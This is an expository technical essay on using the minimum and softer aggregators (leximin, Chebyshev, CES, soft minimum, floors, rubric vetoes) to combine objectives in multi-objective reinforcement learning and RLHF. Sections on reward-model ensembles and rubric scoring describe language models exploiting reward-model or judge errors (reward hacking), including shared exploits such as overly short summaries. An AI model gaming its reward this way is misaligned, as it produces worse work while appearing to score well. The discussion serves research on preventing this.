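Sometimes the minimum is what the designer cares about. If a computing job needs 2 processors, 3 gigabytes of memory and 4 gigabytes of disk space, the number of jobs a server can run is the smallest of processors/2, memory/3 and disk/4. Extra memory doesn't help a server that has run out of processors. The problems below arise when a designer uses the minimum to protect objectives that can partly make up for one another.

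The minimum can also select outcomes that no weighted sum selects. Among (100, 0), (0, 100) and (45, 45), it selects (45, 45). A designer can make it select any Pareto-optimal outcome with positive levels by dividing each component by its level in that outcome. That outcome then scores 1, and another could score higher only by beating it on every component, which Pareto optimality rules out.

In Deep Sea Treasure, if the submarine's score is the smaller of treasure/50 and (20 − steps)/6, its best choice is the 50-point treasure, which takes 14 steps to reach. That treasure scores 1, while the 74-point treasure scores 0.5 and the 24-point treasure 0.48. Depending on the constants, a minimum of this form can make any of the ten treasures the best choice, compared with only two under linear weights.

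### Training for the worst objective

Like the product, the minimum is non-linear, so standard reinforcement-learning methods can't maximize it directly. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) gets around this by using the fact that the lowest of several numbers is also their lowest possible weighted average. Maximizing the minimum therefore amounts to maximizing a weighted average whose weights are chosen to make the best achievable result as low as possible.

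The algorithm alternates between improving the policy for the current weights and updating the weights. To update them, it tries small random changes, fits a straight line to the results and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the best weighted sum.

Even with the right weights, a program can leave one objective at zero. Suppose it repeatedly chooses among rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The adversary's weights are one half each, so (3, 0) and (0, 3) tie for best, and a program that always picks the same one earns nothing on the other objective. The max-min policy picks between the two at random with equal probability and earns an average of 1.5 per step on each objective. Park and colleagues add a small bonus for randomness, which leads the program to this mixture. For a program that acts only once, like the submarine with fuel for one voyage, (1, 1) would be the better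 choice.

The method was tested in a maze called Four-Room, which contained one item of type 1 and three of type 2, and on a simulated traffic light, where each direction's reward is the negative of its waiting time.

| Method | Type 1 items (of 1) | Type 2 items (of 3) | Worst direction at the traffic light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 0.76 | 2.56 | −2,397 |
| Expected minimum | 0.64 | 0.60 | −1,837 |
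| Park and colleagues | 0.96 | 2.88 | −1,455 |

The maze is a poor test of the aggregator, because a program can collect all four items and the two objectives don't conflict. The same outcome maximizes both the sum and the minimum, so the equal-weight program fell short because it learned badly. The traffic light is a better test. More cars came from the north and south, and the algorithm put 73% of its weight on those two directions. The standard deviation of the four returns was 175, compared with 937 under equal weights.

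The second row shows how a veto can slow learning. That program takes the minimum before averaging. Its value estimates start at zero and change only once it has collected both types of item, which rarely happens early in training. Until then, improving on one objective brings no reward.

Later work made the method more reliable and questioned how strict it needs to be. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion* (Byeon, Park and colleagues, 2025) treats the problem as a game between the policy and the weights, and proves that the final policy converges to the solution. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) instead uses a Gini welfare function, which gives every objective some weight but gives worse-off objectives more. It finds that policies are fairer when they can remember past rewards or act at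 random.

*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with four objectives and positive rewards, the best policy for a CES score with ρ of about −13 achieves at least 90% of the highest possible minimum. This makes it less important to use the exact minimum as the score.

### Language models and minority preferences

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers ask people which of two responses they prefer and fit a *reward model* that predicts their choices. They then train a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If people disagree, a single reward model averages their preferences, and larger groups count for more.

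*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect with two groups of users simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large, the figures were 72% and 42%, so the model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss would.

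The alternative fits several reward models. It assigns each user to the reward model that best predicts that user's choices, refits the models, and repeats. After four rounds, it had sorted all users correctly. During training, it repeatedly picks the group of users with the lowest average reward and updates the language model to raise that group's reward.

Chakraborty and colleagues trained Tulu2-7B, an open language model, on three pairs of groups. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's responses with the original model's, judging by each group's preferences. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the trained model won when judged by the preferences of the second group in each pair, which is the minority when the sizes differ.

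| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 60.0 | 56.0 | 55.6 |
| One reward model, equal groups | 52.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| One reward model, groups of 10 to 1 | 45.1 | 46.0 | 45.0 |

The minority gained without making the other group worse off, since that group did about as well under MaxMin-RLHF as under a single reward model. However, MaxMin-RLHF seems to have been trained on groups of equal size, which makes the middle row the fairer comparison. MaxMin-RLHF beats that row by 2 to 8 points. With only 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of roughly 7 points, so the evidence for an advantage is weak.

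In a smaller experiment with film reviews, 80% of users preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. MaxMin-RLHF satisfied both groups, while a single reward model produced positive but long reviews. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated this experiment with smaller minorities and found that, under MaxMin-RLHF, the minority does nearly as well as the majority only when its share is at least about 20%, the share used in the original experiment.

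A small group makes few choices, which leaves too little data to train an accurate reward model for it. The minimum rule can only raise the reward that this model estimates. Mukherjee and colleagues let all groups share one layer of the reward model, trained on everyone's choices, and fit only the last step separately for each group. This raised win rates by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF.

### Several estimates of one reward

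Developers also take a minimum over reward models that are all supposed to measure the same thing. A language model trained on a single reward model eventually learns to exploit the reward model's errors, so the reward keeps rising while the true quality of the responses falls (*overoptimization*). If the reward is the lowest of five reward models' scores, an error helps the language model only if all five make it.

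Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the idea using a large reward model in place of human judgment. This model labelled pairs of responses, and five much smaller reward models learned from the labels. In some runs, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

Selecting the best of up to 12,500 responses by the minimum of five reward models' scores led to no overoptimization, even when some labels were wrong. Final quality was up to 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to 75% higher when they were noisy. Selecting by the average score brought gains of similar size, which suggests that much of the benefit came from using five models. But the average did lead to overoptimization when the labels were noisy.

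In reinforcement learning, the minimum rule reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original language model prevented overoptimization with no notable loss of quality. With a single reward model, preventing it required a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered quality.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic about the minimum. Using preferences from human annotators, they found that it performed worse than the mean, the median and the mean minus one standard deviation. Noise may be the reason. If five models have independent, normally distributed errors, their minimum is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the true value. It therefore penalizes disagreement about as much as subtracting one standard deviation does, but it is noisier because it uses only one model's score.

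Eisenstein and colleagues also found errors that every model in an ensemble shared. Language models trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answers. Ensembles did better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning, as in the experiments of Coste and colleagues. But even the more diverse ensembles didn't stop these exploits.

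The minimum is still in use, and *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) builds on it. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives the mean, the minimum and the mean minus a variance penalty as approximations or limits of one expression. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes that developers need information from outside the ensemble to estimate the risk from errors that all members share. No aggregator can remove such errors, because if five models give the same wrong score, any average of their scores is also that score.

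### A component that cannot rise

Suppose a language model can't score above 0.4 in Icelandic, because it has seen too little Icelandic text, and scores 0.9 in English. The minimum is 0.4 whether its English improves, stays at 0.9 or falls to 0.4, so an optimizer has no reason to improve the model's English or to keep it above 0.4.

Any other small pressure then determines English quality. If the developers add a small penalty for long responses or for moving away from the original model, the optimizer will let English quality fall as far as 0.4 to reduce that penalty.

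When one component is stuck at a low value, examining more options does little to raise the other under the minimum rule. Suppose component 2 is 20 in every option, while component 1 is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. All options with component 1 above 20 tie, so the winner's component 1 averages 60 whether the optimizer examines nine options or a million. Under the product rule, it averages 90 with nine options and almost 100 with a million.

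The Four-Room maze has such a ceiling. There is only one item of type 1, so collecting one item of type 2 gives the same minimum as collecting all three. The program that Park and colleagues trained still collected 2.88 type 2 items on average, probably because it learns through a weighted sum, where any positive weight on type 2 rewards every extra item.

### A component that is expensive to raise

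Now suppose both components can rise, but a unit of component 1 costs 99 and a unit of component 2 costs 1. With a budget of 100, the optimizer chooses as follows:

| Score | Component 1 | Component 2 | Share of budget spent on component 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (equal weights) | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| Product rule | 0.5 | 50 | 50% |
| Harmonic mean (σ = 0.5) | 0.9 | 9.1 | 91% |
| Minimum rule | 1 | 1 | 99% |

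Switching from the product to the minimum adds half a unit of component 1 and removes 49 units of component 2. Similarly, a hospital following the minimum rule would spend nearly its whole budget on a patient who barely benefits from treatment, as long as that patient remained the worst off.

Whether the minimum rule's choice of (1, 1) is a mistake depends on the true value. If the components are left and right shoes, (1, 1) is the best choice, because 50 right shoes are useless with only half a left shoe. If the true value is the geometric mean, (1, 1) is worth 1, while the option that maximizes the product is worth 5. If the true value is the sum, (1, 1) is worth 2, while the best available option is worth 100.

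Under the minimum rule, a better technique for component 2 hardly raises the score. Even if component 2 required no resources, the score would rise only from 1 to 1.01, because component 1 already takes 99% of the budget.

### The component with the lowest measurement

The minimum rule compares the levels of different components, so its result depends on their units. If a city has 40 kilometres of road and 60 clinics, roads have the veto because 40 is the lower number. Counting clinics in dozens lowers their level to 5 and gives them the veto instead. Under a product, the same change divides every score by 12, so the ranking of options stays the same.

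The zero point matters too, and reward models don't have a natural one. They learn from choices between two responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to both rewards changes no prediction. Suppose one policy gives two groups of users rewards of 3 and 1, and another gives both groups 2. The second policy has the higher minimum. If we subtract 5 from all of the first group's rewards, which doesn't change that group's preferences, the policies give (−2, 1) and (−3, 2), and the first policy has the higher minimum.

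Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the minimum of several reward models is meaningless unless the models share a common zero. They train each model so that its rewards for the two responses in a pair sum to nearly zero. MaxMin-RLHF compares groups using the same kind of reward model, so it also needs a common zero. Even then, the lowest reward may not belong to the group that the language model serves worst. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that, in their setting, it belongs to the group whose rewards imply the most spread-out distribution over responses, which is roughly the group that cares least which response it gets.

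Random error also affects which component holds the veto, and this effect grows with the number of components. Suppose n components are equally good, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1.

| Number of components | Average of the lowest measurement, relative to the true level |
|---|---|
| 2 | −0.6 |
| 4 | −1.0 |
| 10 | −1.5 |
| 100 | −2.5 |

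With 100 components, the lowest measurement mostly reflects random error. If one component is actually one unit worse than the other 99, it has the lowest measurement only about 8% of the time. Otherwise, the optimizer works on the wrong component. Repeated measurements solve this problem if the errors are independent, but not if a component's measurements are always too low.

Components measured with more error are also more likely to have the lowest measurement and so determine the overall score. If ten components are equally good, and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 for nine of them and 1 for the tenth, the tenth has the lowest measurement about 44% of the time.

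A similar problem arises in machine learning when developers train a model to minimize its error on whichever group of data it predicts worst. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) shows that such training can favor the group with the noisiest labels. In the paper's example, every label in group 1 is 0.1, while the labels in group 2 are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model must predict the same number for both groups, either 0.3 or 0.6, and its error is the average squared distance from the labels.

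| Prediction | Error on group 1 | Error on group 2 | Worst error | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimizing the worst error selects a prediction of 0.6, although the groups' true averages are 0.1 and 0.5, and a prediction of 0.3 would be within 0.2 of both. Group 2 always has the larger error because its values are random, so its error alone determines the choice, even though no prediction can bring it below 0.25.

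Agarwal and Zhang propose comparing each group with its own best achievable result. A group's *regret* is its error minus the lowest error any available prediction would give it. For group 2, the lowest available error is 0.26, so predicting 0.3 causes a regret of only 0.03. Minimizing the worst regret selects a prediction of 0.3.

### Measuring from the status quo

Suppose a city has 30 units of road and 50 clinics, and a proposal would change this to 40 and 49. The minimum level rises from 30 to 40, so the minimum rule accepts the proposal. But if the rule is applied to changes from the status quo instead of levels, the proposal scores (+10, −1) and doing nothing scores (0, 0). The rule then rejects the proposal, even though the loss falls on the component that was better off. Applying the rule to changes therefore gives each component a veto over any proposal that harms it.

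In *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas raise this problem for AI systems designed to have a low impact on their surroundings. Such a system has to compare the effects of acting with those of doing nothing. They argue that with dozens of objectives, doing nothing would probably win most of the time, because almost any action is bad for at least one of them.

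Adding objectives can make harmless actions rare. If an action has an independent 10% chance of harming each objective, it harms none of two objectives 81% of the time, none of 30 objectives 4% of the time, and none of 50 objectives 0.5% of the time. A system with 50 objectives and ten such actions available would have a harmless option about one time in 20. Real harms may well be correlated, which would make harmless actions more common. Smith and colleagues tested their methods only in small grid worlds with two objectives, so their experiments don't show how often a larger system would have no harmless action available.

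Raising σ does not necessarily solve this problem. The city's proposal also fails under Nash's bargaining rule if the disagreement point is the status quo, because nobody accepts a deal that leaves them worse off. The veto comes from setting zero at the status quo and treating every component as essential.

### Checklists with a veto

Developers have recently begun to use vetoes deliberately when they train language models with *rubrics*. A rubric is a checklist for a particular task, and a second language model judges which criteria a response meets. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) labels each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall. Its instructions for writing rubrics define an essential criterion as one whose omission invalidates the response.

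The usual score, however, is a weighted sum. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a response can then miss a critical criterion and recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones. Suppose an essential criterion has a weight of 5, three important ones have 3 each and an optional one has 1. A response that meets everything except the essential criterion scores 10/15, which is higher than the 8/15 for a response that meets the essential criterion and only one important one.

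As an alternative, the paper describes treating several criteria as a single item that counts only if all of them hold. Failing any one of them then loses the weight of the whole group but does not affect the rest of the reward.

*CARE* (2026) applies a stricter rule to criteria meant to stop the model from exploiting the judge. It multiplies the ordinary rubric score by 1 if the response meets all of these criteria and by 0 if it violates any. Each criterion contributes a factor of 0 or 1, so the product of the factors equals their minimum. The paper reports that similar vetoes have worked in earlier studies, including *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang et al., 2025). In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for both the final answer and the other criteria.

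These designs avoid several of the failures above. Only a few criteria carry a veto, and a response can fully meet all of them, so no criterion stuck at a low score stops improvements on the rest from counting. Once a response meets those few, strength on one of the other criteria can still make up for weakness on another.

Measurement error remains a problem. If the judge wrongly reports a violation 2% of the time on each of ten veto criteria, and these errors are independent, a flawless response loses its entire reward 18% of the time. Under a weighted sum, the same errors would reduce the reward by only 2% on average.

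Strict vetoes can also leave the model with nothing to learn from. Suppose only 5% of its responses meet every veto criterion, and GRPO compares eight responses at a time. In about two-thirds of the groups, all eight score zero, so the comparison doesn't show which responses came closest to passing.

### Repairs that keep priority for the worst off

*Leximin* compares outcomes by their worst component first. If those are equal, it compares the second worst, and so on. (Smith and colleagues instead use the word for a fixed order of priority among objectives.) When component 2 is stuck at 20, leximin still gives the optimizer a reason to improve component 1 and to avoid letting it fall.

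Leximin doesn't fix the minimum rule's other failures. Any gain for the worst component, however small, still outweighs any gain elsewhere, so leximin, like the minimum rule, chooses (1, 1) even when raising component 1 to 1 takes 99 units of resources. Its fix for ceilings is also fragile, because it works only when the worst values are exactly tied. Leximin prefers (21, 20.01) to (60, 20) because its worst value is 0.01 higher, a difference that measurement error alone can produce.

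Leximin is also awkward to train on. When levels can vary continuously, no single numerical score can reproduce its ranking of outcomes, so a designer can't use it as a reward. The optimizer has to find the highest possible minimum, hold it fixed as a constraint, and then maximize the next-lowest component.

The *augmented Chebyshev* score is easier to use. It adds a small multiple of the sum to the minimum:

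score = min(x1, x2) + ε·(x1 + x2)

With ε = 0.001, increasing component 1 still raises the score when component 2 is stuck at its ceiling. The score ranks (60, 20) above (21, 20.01) because the extra 39 units of component 1 add 0.039, while the lower minimum subtracts only 0.01. Leximin would reverse this ranking because of the tiny difference in the minimum.

But the small sum also makes sacrifice possible again. Giving up one unit of the worse component lowers the score by 1 + ε, and each unit of the better one raises it by ε. At ε = 0.001, gaining 1,001 units of the better component makes up for losing one unit of the worse.

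In the example with costs of 99 and 1, the optimizer can get only 99 units of component 2 by giving up its one unit of component 1, so it stays at (1, 1). If the cost of component 2 falls to 0.05, it can get 1,980 and moves to (0, 2,000). Raising ε means fewer units are enough to trigger this move, but lowering it weakens the protection against freezing. A designer who doesn't know what techniques the optimizer will find can't be sure that any positive ε is small enough to prevent the move.

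Using regret instead of utility levels changes more of the results. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) trains agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, using both the worst utility and the worst regret as objectives. If a partner is so bad that every strategy fails, it holds the veto under worst utility, but it causes no regret because the agent couldn't have done better.

Regret still depends on units if the designer measures it as a difference. With costs of 99 and 1, the optimizer could get at most 1.01 of component 1 or 100 of component 2. Its regret for component 1 can't exceed 1.01, so minimizing the larger regret leads to about (0.01, 99), which nearly abandons component 1.

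Dividing each level by its best achievable value avoids this. The optimizer then maximizes the lowest fraction and chooses (0.5, 50), the same point it chooses under the product rule. In bargaining theory, this is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, with zero as the disagreement point.

The next table applies each rule to three examples. In the first example, the costs are 1 and 2, and component 2 can't exceed 20. In the third example, the first three rules measure changes from the status quo, while the fourth compares levels with the best available levels.

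| Rule | Component 2 capped at 20 | Component 1 costs 99 | Accepts the city's proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | (20, 20) | (1, 1) | No |
| Leximin | (60, 20) | (1, 1) | No |
| Augmented Chebyshev, ε = 0.001 | (60, 20) | (1, 1) | No |
| Lowest fraction of best achievable level | (71, 14) | (0.5, 50) | Yes |

The last rule avoids freezing, runaway spending and the status quo veto in these examples, and it doesn't depend on the choice of units. But it no longer provides the original guarantee. In the first example, component 2 falls from 20 to 14, although the optimizer could have kept it at its ceiling.

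It also requires an estimate of the best achievable level of every component, which may mean training a separate optimizer for each. Errors in those estimates can change which component holds the veto, just as errors in the levels can. If a designer overestimates what is possible for one component, that component will always seem far behind.

Regret has its own form of the veto, as another example from Agarwal and Zhang shows. Here, ε stands for any small positive number.

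| Model | Error on group 1 | Error on group 2 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 + ε | 0.4 | 0.5 + ε |

Minimizing the worst regret selects model B because group 1's regret is slightly higher under model C, even though C cuts group 2's error from 0.9 to 0.4. Minimizing the worst error selects C, which Agarwal and Zhang consider arguably the right choice.

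The result also depends on model A, which neither rule selects. Without A, the best achievable error for group 1 would be 0.5 instead of 0. Model C's worst regret would then be ε, and both rules would select C. Minimizing regret therefore violates Nash's condition that removing unchosen options shouldn't change the choice. When a strong optimizer uses this rule, discovering a new extreme option for one component can change the outcomes for all the others, even if the optimizer never uses that option.

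## Rules between the sum and the minimum

Designers often want more protection than a sum gives, without letting one low component block every other gain. They can choose a CES exponent ρ between 1 and minus infinity, replace the CES formula with an exponential, flatten each component's contribution above a certain level, or put a floor under one component and leave the rest of the score unchanged. These rules can look alike at the levels a designer tests but differ in which component an optimizer sacrifices once another becomes easier to increase.

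### Exponents close to the minimum

With a CES score, the optimizer shifts its budget away from the component that takes more resources per unit, relative to its weight, if σ is above 1, and toward that component if σ is below 1.

The exponent of about −13 that Kim and colleagues give for four objectives comes from a general formula. For N components and a guarantee of at least a fraction α of the best achievable minimum, the exponent is

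ρ = −ln N / ln(1/α)

To see why, suppose the worst component is at level m. The score is highest relative to m when the other components are so large that their negative powers add almost nothing to the sum. With equal weights, the bracket then approaches m^ρ/N and the score approaches m·N^(1/|ρ|). The score is therefore at most N^(1/|ρ|) times the minimum, and setting this factor to 1/α gives the formula.

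With α = 0.9, the exponent is about −22 for ten components and −44 for 100. By contrast, a harmonic mean (ρ = −1) of ten components can be almost ten times the lowest component.

An exponent of −22 means σ = 0.043, so the rule behaves almost like the minimum. When the unit costs are 99 and 1, the optimizer chooses about (1.0, 1.2) instead of the minimum rule's (1, 1), and it still spends 99% of the budget on component 1. A designer who doesn't want one low component to determine the score needs an exponent much closer to zero, which also weakens the guarantee about the worst component.

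### The exponential soft minimum

CES scores with ρ below 1 generally need levels of zero or more, but rewards are often negative. The *exponential soft minimum* accepts any number:

score = −(1/β)·ln(e^(−β·x1) + e^(−β·x2))

The positive constant β sets how strict the rule is. As β grows, the lowest component dominates the sum of exponentials and the score approaches the minimum. With n components, the score is at most ln(n)/β below the minimum.

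One unit of component 2 makes up for e^(β·(x1 − x2)) units of component 1. Setting this equal to the cost ratio gives

x1 − x2 = ln(c2/c1) / β

Costs therefore determine the difference between the two levels, whereas under CES they determine the ratio. The table shows the optimizer's choice when the unit costs are 1 and 2.

| β | Budget of 100 | Budget of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | (100, 0) | (795, 102) |
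| 0.01 | (80, 10) | (380, 310) |
| 0.1 | (38, 31) | (338, 331) |

A larger budget alone now shifts the mix toward balance. When both components are at level x, the elasticity of substitution is 1/(β·x), so they are substitutes at levels below 1/β and complements above. At β = 0.001 and a budget of 100, the optimizer buys none of component 2, because the first unit of a missing component adds only a finite amount to the score. With a budget of 1,000, it buys 102 units of component 2.

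The same property means the rule barely rewards further increases in a component that is already high. Suppose component 2 can't rise above 20 and component 1 has reached 60. Another unit of component 1 raises the score by about 0.02 at β = 0.1, but by only about 4·10^−18 at β = 1, so almost any other pressure on the optimizer will outweigh it. The effect of a given β also depends on the components' units and zero points. For example, at β = 0.1, adding 7 to component 2 alone has the same effect as halving its weight.

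*Smooth Tchebycheff scalarization* applies the soft minimum to shortfalls. The designer chooses an ideal level z and a weight w for each component, and the optimizer maximizes

score = −μ·ln(e^(w1·(z1 − x1)/μ) + e^(w2·(z2 − x2)/μ))

A small μ makes the rule strict. The optimizer gives the least priority to the component nearest its ideal after weighting. If the ideals are the best achievable levels, 100 and 50 in the running example, and each weight is one divided by the ideal, the optimizer chooses (50, 25) for any μ. If the designer wrongly believes that component 2 could reach 100, the optimizer chooses (38, 31) at μ = 0.1. In Lu and Jiang's comparison of nine algorithms, this rule didn't prevent the collapse on instruction following either.

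### Transforms that flatten out

Another approach transforms each component separately and adds the results. Wang and colleagues proposed one such transform for language-model rewards in 2024, the *log-sigmoid*:

u(x) = −ln(1 + e^(−(x − r)))

Here r is a reference reward, such as the reward for an acceptable response. In the usual statistical model of human preferences, e^u is the probability that a person prefers the new response to the reference. Adding the transformed rewards therefore applies the product rule to these probabilities.

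The score rises by 0.5 per unit of reward when an objective is at its reference, by 0.007 when it is five units above and by 0.993 when it is five units below. Raising an objective that is already well above its reference therefore adds almost nothing. But the rate never exceeds 1, so when two objectives are both far below their references, the score behaves like a sum. The optimizer then raises the easier objective and may let the harder one fall, until the easier one passes its reference.

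Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, designed several transforms that penalize losses more heavily than they reward gains:

- Exponential loss aversion (ELA) uses 1 − e^(−x) everywhere. Adding these terms ranks outcomes exactly as the soft minimum with β = 1 does.
- SFELLA, a split function, uses 1 − e^(−x) for losses and ln(x + 1) for gains.
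- LELA adds a linear term, giving x + 1 − e^(−x).

The transforms differ most in how large a loss in one component they allow the optimizer to offset with a gain in another. Suppose both components start at zero, which is also the log-sigmoid's reference, and an optimizer finds an action that raises component 1 and lowers component 2. The table gives the gain in component 1 that exactly offsets each loss in component 2.

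| Score | Loss of 0.5 | Loss of 1 | Loss of 2 | Loss of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| LELA | 0.7 | 1.9 | 7.4 | 21 |
| SFELLA | 0.9 | 4.6 | 594 | 194 million |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.7 | 2.6 | no gain is enough | no gain is enough |
| ELA | 1.0 | no gain is enough | no gain is enough | no gain is enough |

The last two scores cap what component 1 can contribute, which limits how much of component 2 the optimizer will give up for it. From this starting point, it will give up at most 1.1 units under the log-sigmoid and 0.7 under ELA. The limit depends on the starting point, though. If component 1 began ten units below its reference under the log-sigmoid, the optimizer could accept a fall of almost 11 units in component 2 to raise it.

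### Floors

A floor allows no substitution below a threshold and unlimited substitution above it. Suppose the city maximizes the sum of roads and clinics but must keep at least 20 clinics. If a road costs 1 and a clinic costs 2, it gives up every clinic above the floor and chooses 60 roads and 20 clinics. If the cost of a road falls to 0.01, it chooses 6,000 roads and still keeps 20 clinics.

The designer therefore knows in advance how much of component 2 will remain, whatever techniques the optimizer finds. But there is no limit on how much of the budget the guarantee can take up. If clinics come to cost 5 each, the required 20 take the whole budget, and at any higher price the constraint can't be met.

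The incentive to lower the floor also grows with the optimizer's abilities. Lowering the floor by one clinic would allow two more units of road at the original costs, and 200 more when road costs 0.01. Counting a closed clinic as open would allow the same increase, so a stronger optimizer also gains more from errors in counting clinics.

In training, designers often replace a floor with a penalty for falling below it, because a penalty gives the optimizer something to improve when it starts below the threshold. The penalty also makes substitution possible again. If each missing clinic loses 1,000 points, the city keeps its 20 clinics until closing one frees enough money for more than about 1,000 units of road, and then it closes all of them.

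### Whether a soft rule only delays the loss

The penalty delays the loss of component 2, as an elasticity just above 1 does. Other soft rules prevent that loss, at least when the only change is that each unit of component 1 uses less of the budget. In the next table, the budget is 100 and each unit of component 2 uses 1.

| Score | Component 2 when c1 = 1 | when c1 = 0.01 | when c1 = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
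| CES, σ = 2 | 50 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| CES, σ = 1.25 | 50 | 24 | 9 |
| Product rule | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Exponential soft minimum, β = 0.1 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| Log-sigmoid, both references at 20 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| Sum, with a floor of 20 | at least 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Sum, with a penalty of 1,000 per unit below 20 | at least 20 | 20 | 0 |

For any score that adds up one smooth, concave function u of each component, a short calculation separates the two cases. At an optimum inside the frontier, the last bit of budget adds equally through either component, so u′(x1)/c1 = u′(x2)/c2, where u′ is the gain from one more unit. Rearranging gives the amount spent on component 1:

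c1·x1 = c2·x1·u′(x1) / u′(x2)

As component 1 gets cheaper, x1 grows. If x·u′(x) grows without limit, the right-hand side can stay within the budget only if u′(x2) grows too, so x2 falls toward its lowest level. For a square root (σ = 2), x·u′(x) is √x/2, so the optimizer eventually abandons component 2. For a logarithm, x·u′(x) is always 1, so each component keeps the same share of the budget. For a function with an upper limit, such as ELA, x·u′(x) goes to zero, and component 2 ends up with nearly the whole budget.

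What an optimizer sacrifices depends on the shape of u at levels far above the ones the designer has seen. LELA's behavior in the familiar range can be misleading, because its penalty for losses grows exponentially but its gains become almost linear at high levels. If neither component can go below zero and the budget is large, an optimizer drops component 2 entirely once a unit of it uses more than about twice as much of the budget as a unit of component 1.

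### How much the exponent matters

A designer who uses the CES family still has to pick ρ. Kim and colleagues avoid committing to one value by building a *portfolio*, a small set of policies that includes a nearly optimal one for every ρ from minus infinity to 1. A person can then compare the policies' effects on each group instead of debating the value of ρ.

The algorithm starts at the exponent derived above and finds the best policy there. It then searches for the highest exponent up to which this policy is still good enough, finds the best policy at that point, and repeats until the exponent reaches 1. The search works because a fixed policy's score never falls as the exponent ρ rises. For example, if a policy's score at −5 is at least 90% of the best possible score at −2, the policy scores at least 90% of the best possible at every exponent in between.

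Kim and colleagues tested this in three domains. The first is the taxi game that Fan and colleagues used, with four routes. In the second, an agency divides aid among 12 groups of neighborhoods after a natural disaster, choosing from 10,000 candidate policies. The third uses data from ARMMAN, an Indian charity that sends health messages to mothers by phone. Health workers can call only some of the 2,100 women each week, and the 200 candidate policies favor different age, income and education groups.

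The table shows the portfolio's score at whichever exponent suits it least, as a fraction of the best score found for that exponent.

| Domain | One policy | Two policies | Three policies | Largest portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.00 (five policies) |
| Health calls | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 (seven policies) |
| Taxi | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.99 (ten policies) |

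For the health calls, a single policy came within 8% of the best score at every exponent ρ, so debating which ρ to use would have had little effect on the score. The exponent mattered much more in the taxi game. Policies trained for ten randomly chosen exponents covered the full range no better than a single policy did (0.65), probably because the best policy changes within a narrow band of exponents that random choices tend to miss.

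Their theory offers little reassurance about small errors in ρ. It bounds the loss from using a policy trained for a slightly different exponent, but when the highest reward is ten times the lowest, the bound is informative only if the two exponents differ by less than about 0.04.

A good score at every exponent also doesn't mean that every group is safe. Suppose 12 groups each have 10 units, and a policy takes everything from one of them. The average falls by only 8%, so at ρ = 1 it would count as a 90% approximation. Whoever chooses from a portfolio can see such differences between its policies. In the health domain, the three policies in a portfolio affected age and education groups differently, and in the disaster domain, different policies favored different neighborhoods.

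Finding the policies can take a lot of computation. To build portfolios of three, the algorithm had to find an optimal policy 19 times for disaster aid, 15 times for health calls and 44 times for the taxi. Each search only requires comparing candidates if they already exist, but for a language model it could require another full training run. A method that repeatedly tries the middle of the interval that seems worst covered needed only three searches and reached 0.92, 0.94 and 0.92. Many developers can afford three training runs, but this method has no guarantee.

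### Curvature against weights in small grid worlds

Smith and colleagues compared their transforms with a floor and a plain sum in four small grid worlds that Vamplew and co-authors designed to test whether agents avoid side effects. In two of them, an agent carries bottles along a corridor and may drop some. Dropped bottles break in one world and can be picked up again in the other. In Sokoban, the agent has to move a box out of its way without pushing the box into a corner. In Doors, it can take a shortcut through doors but should close them behind it.

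The agent received a performance reward for finishing quickly and a safety reward that penalized disturbing its surroundings. The researchers judged it by a third score, hidden from the agent, that deducted points for lasting damage, such as 50 for each bottle left on the ground. The floor was a *thresholded lexicographic ordering*, which puts safety first up to a set threshold and then considers performance.

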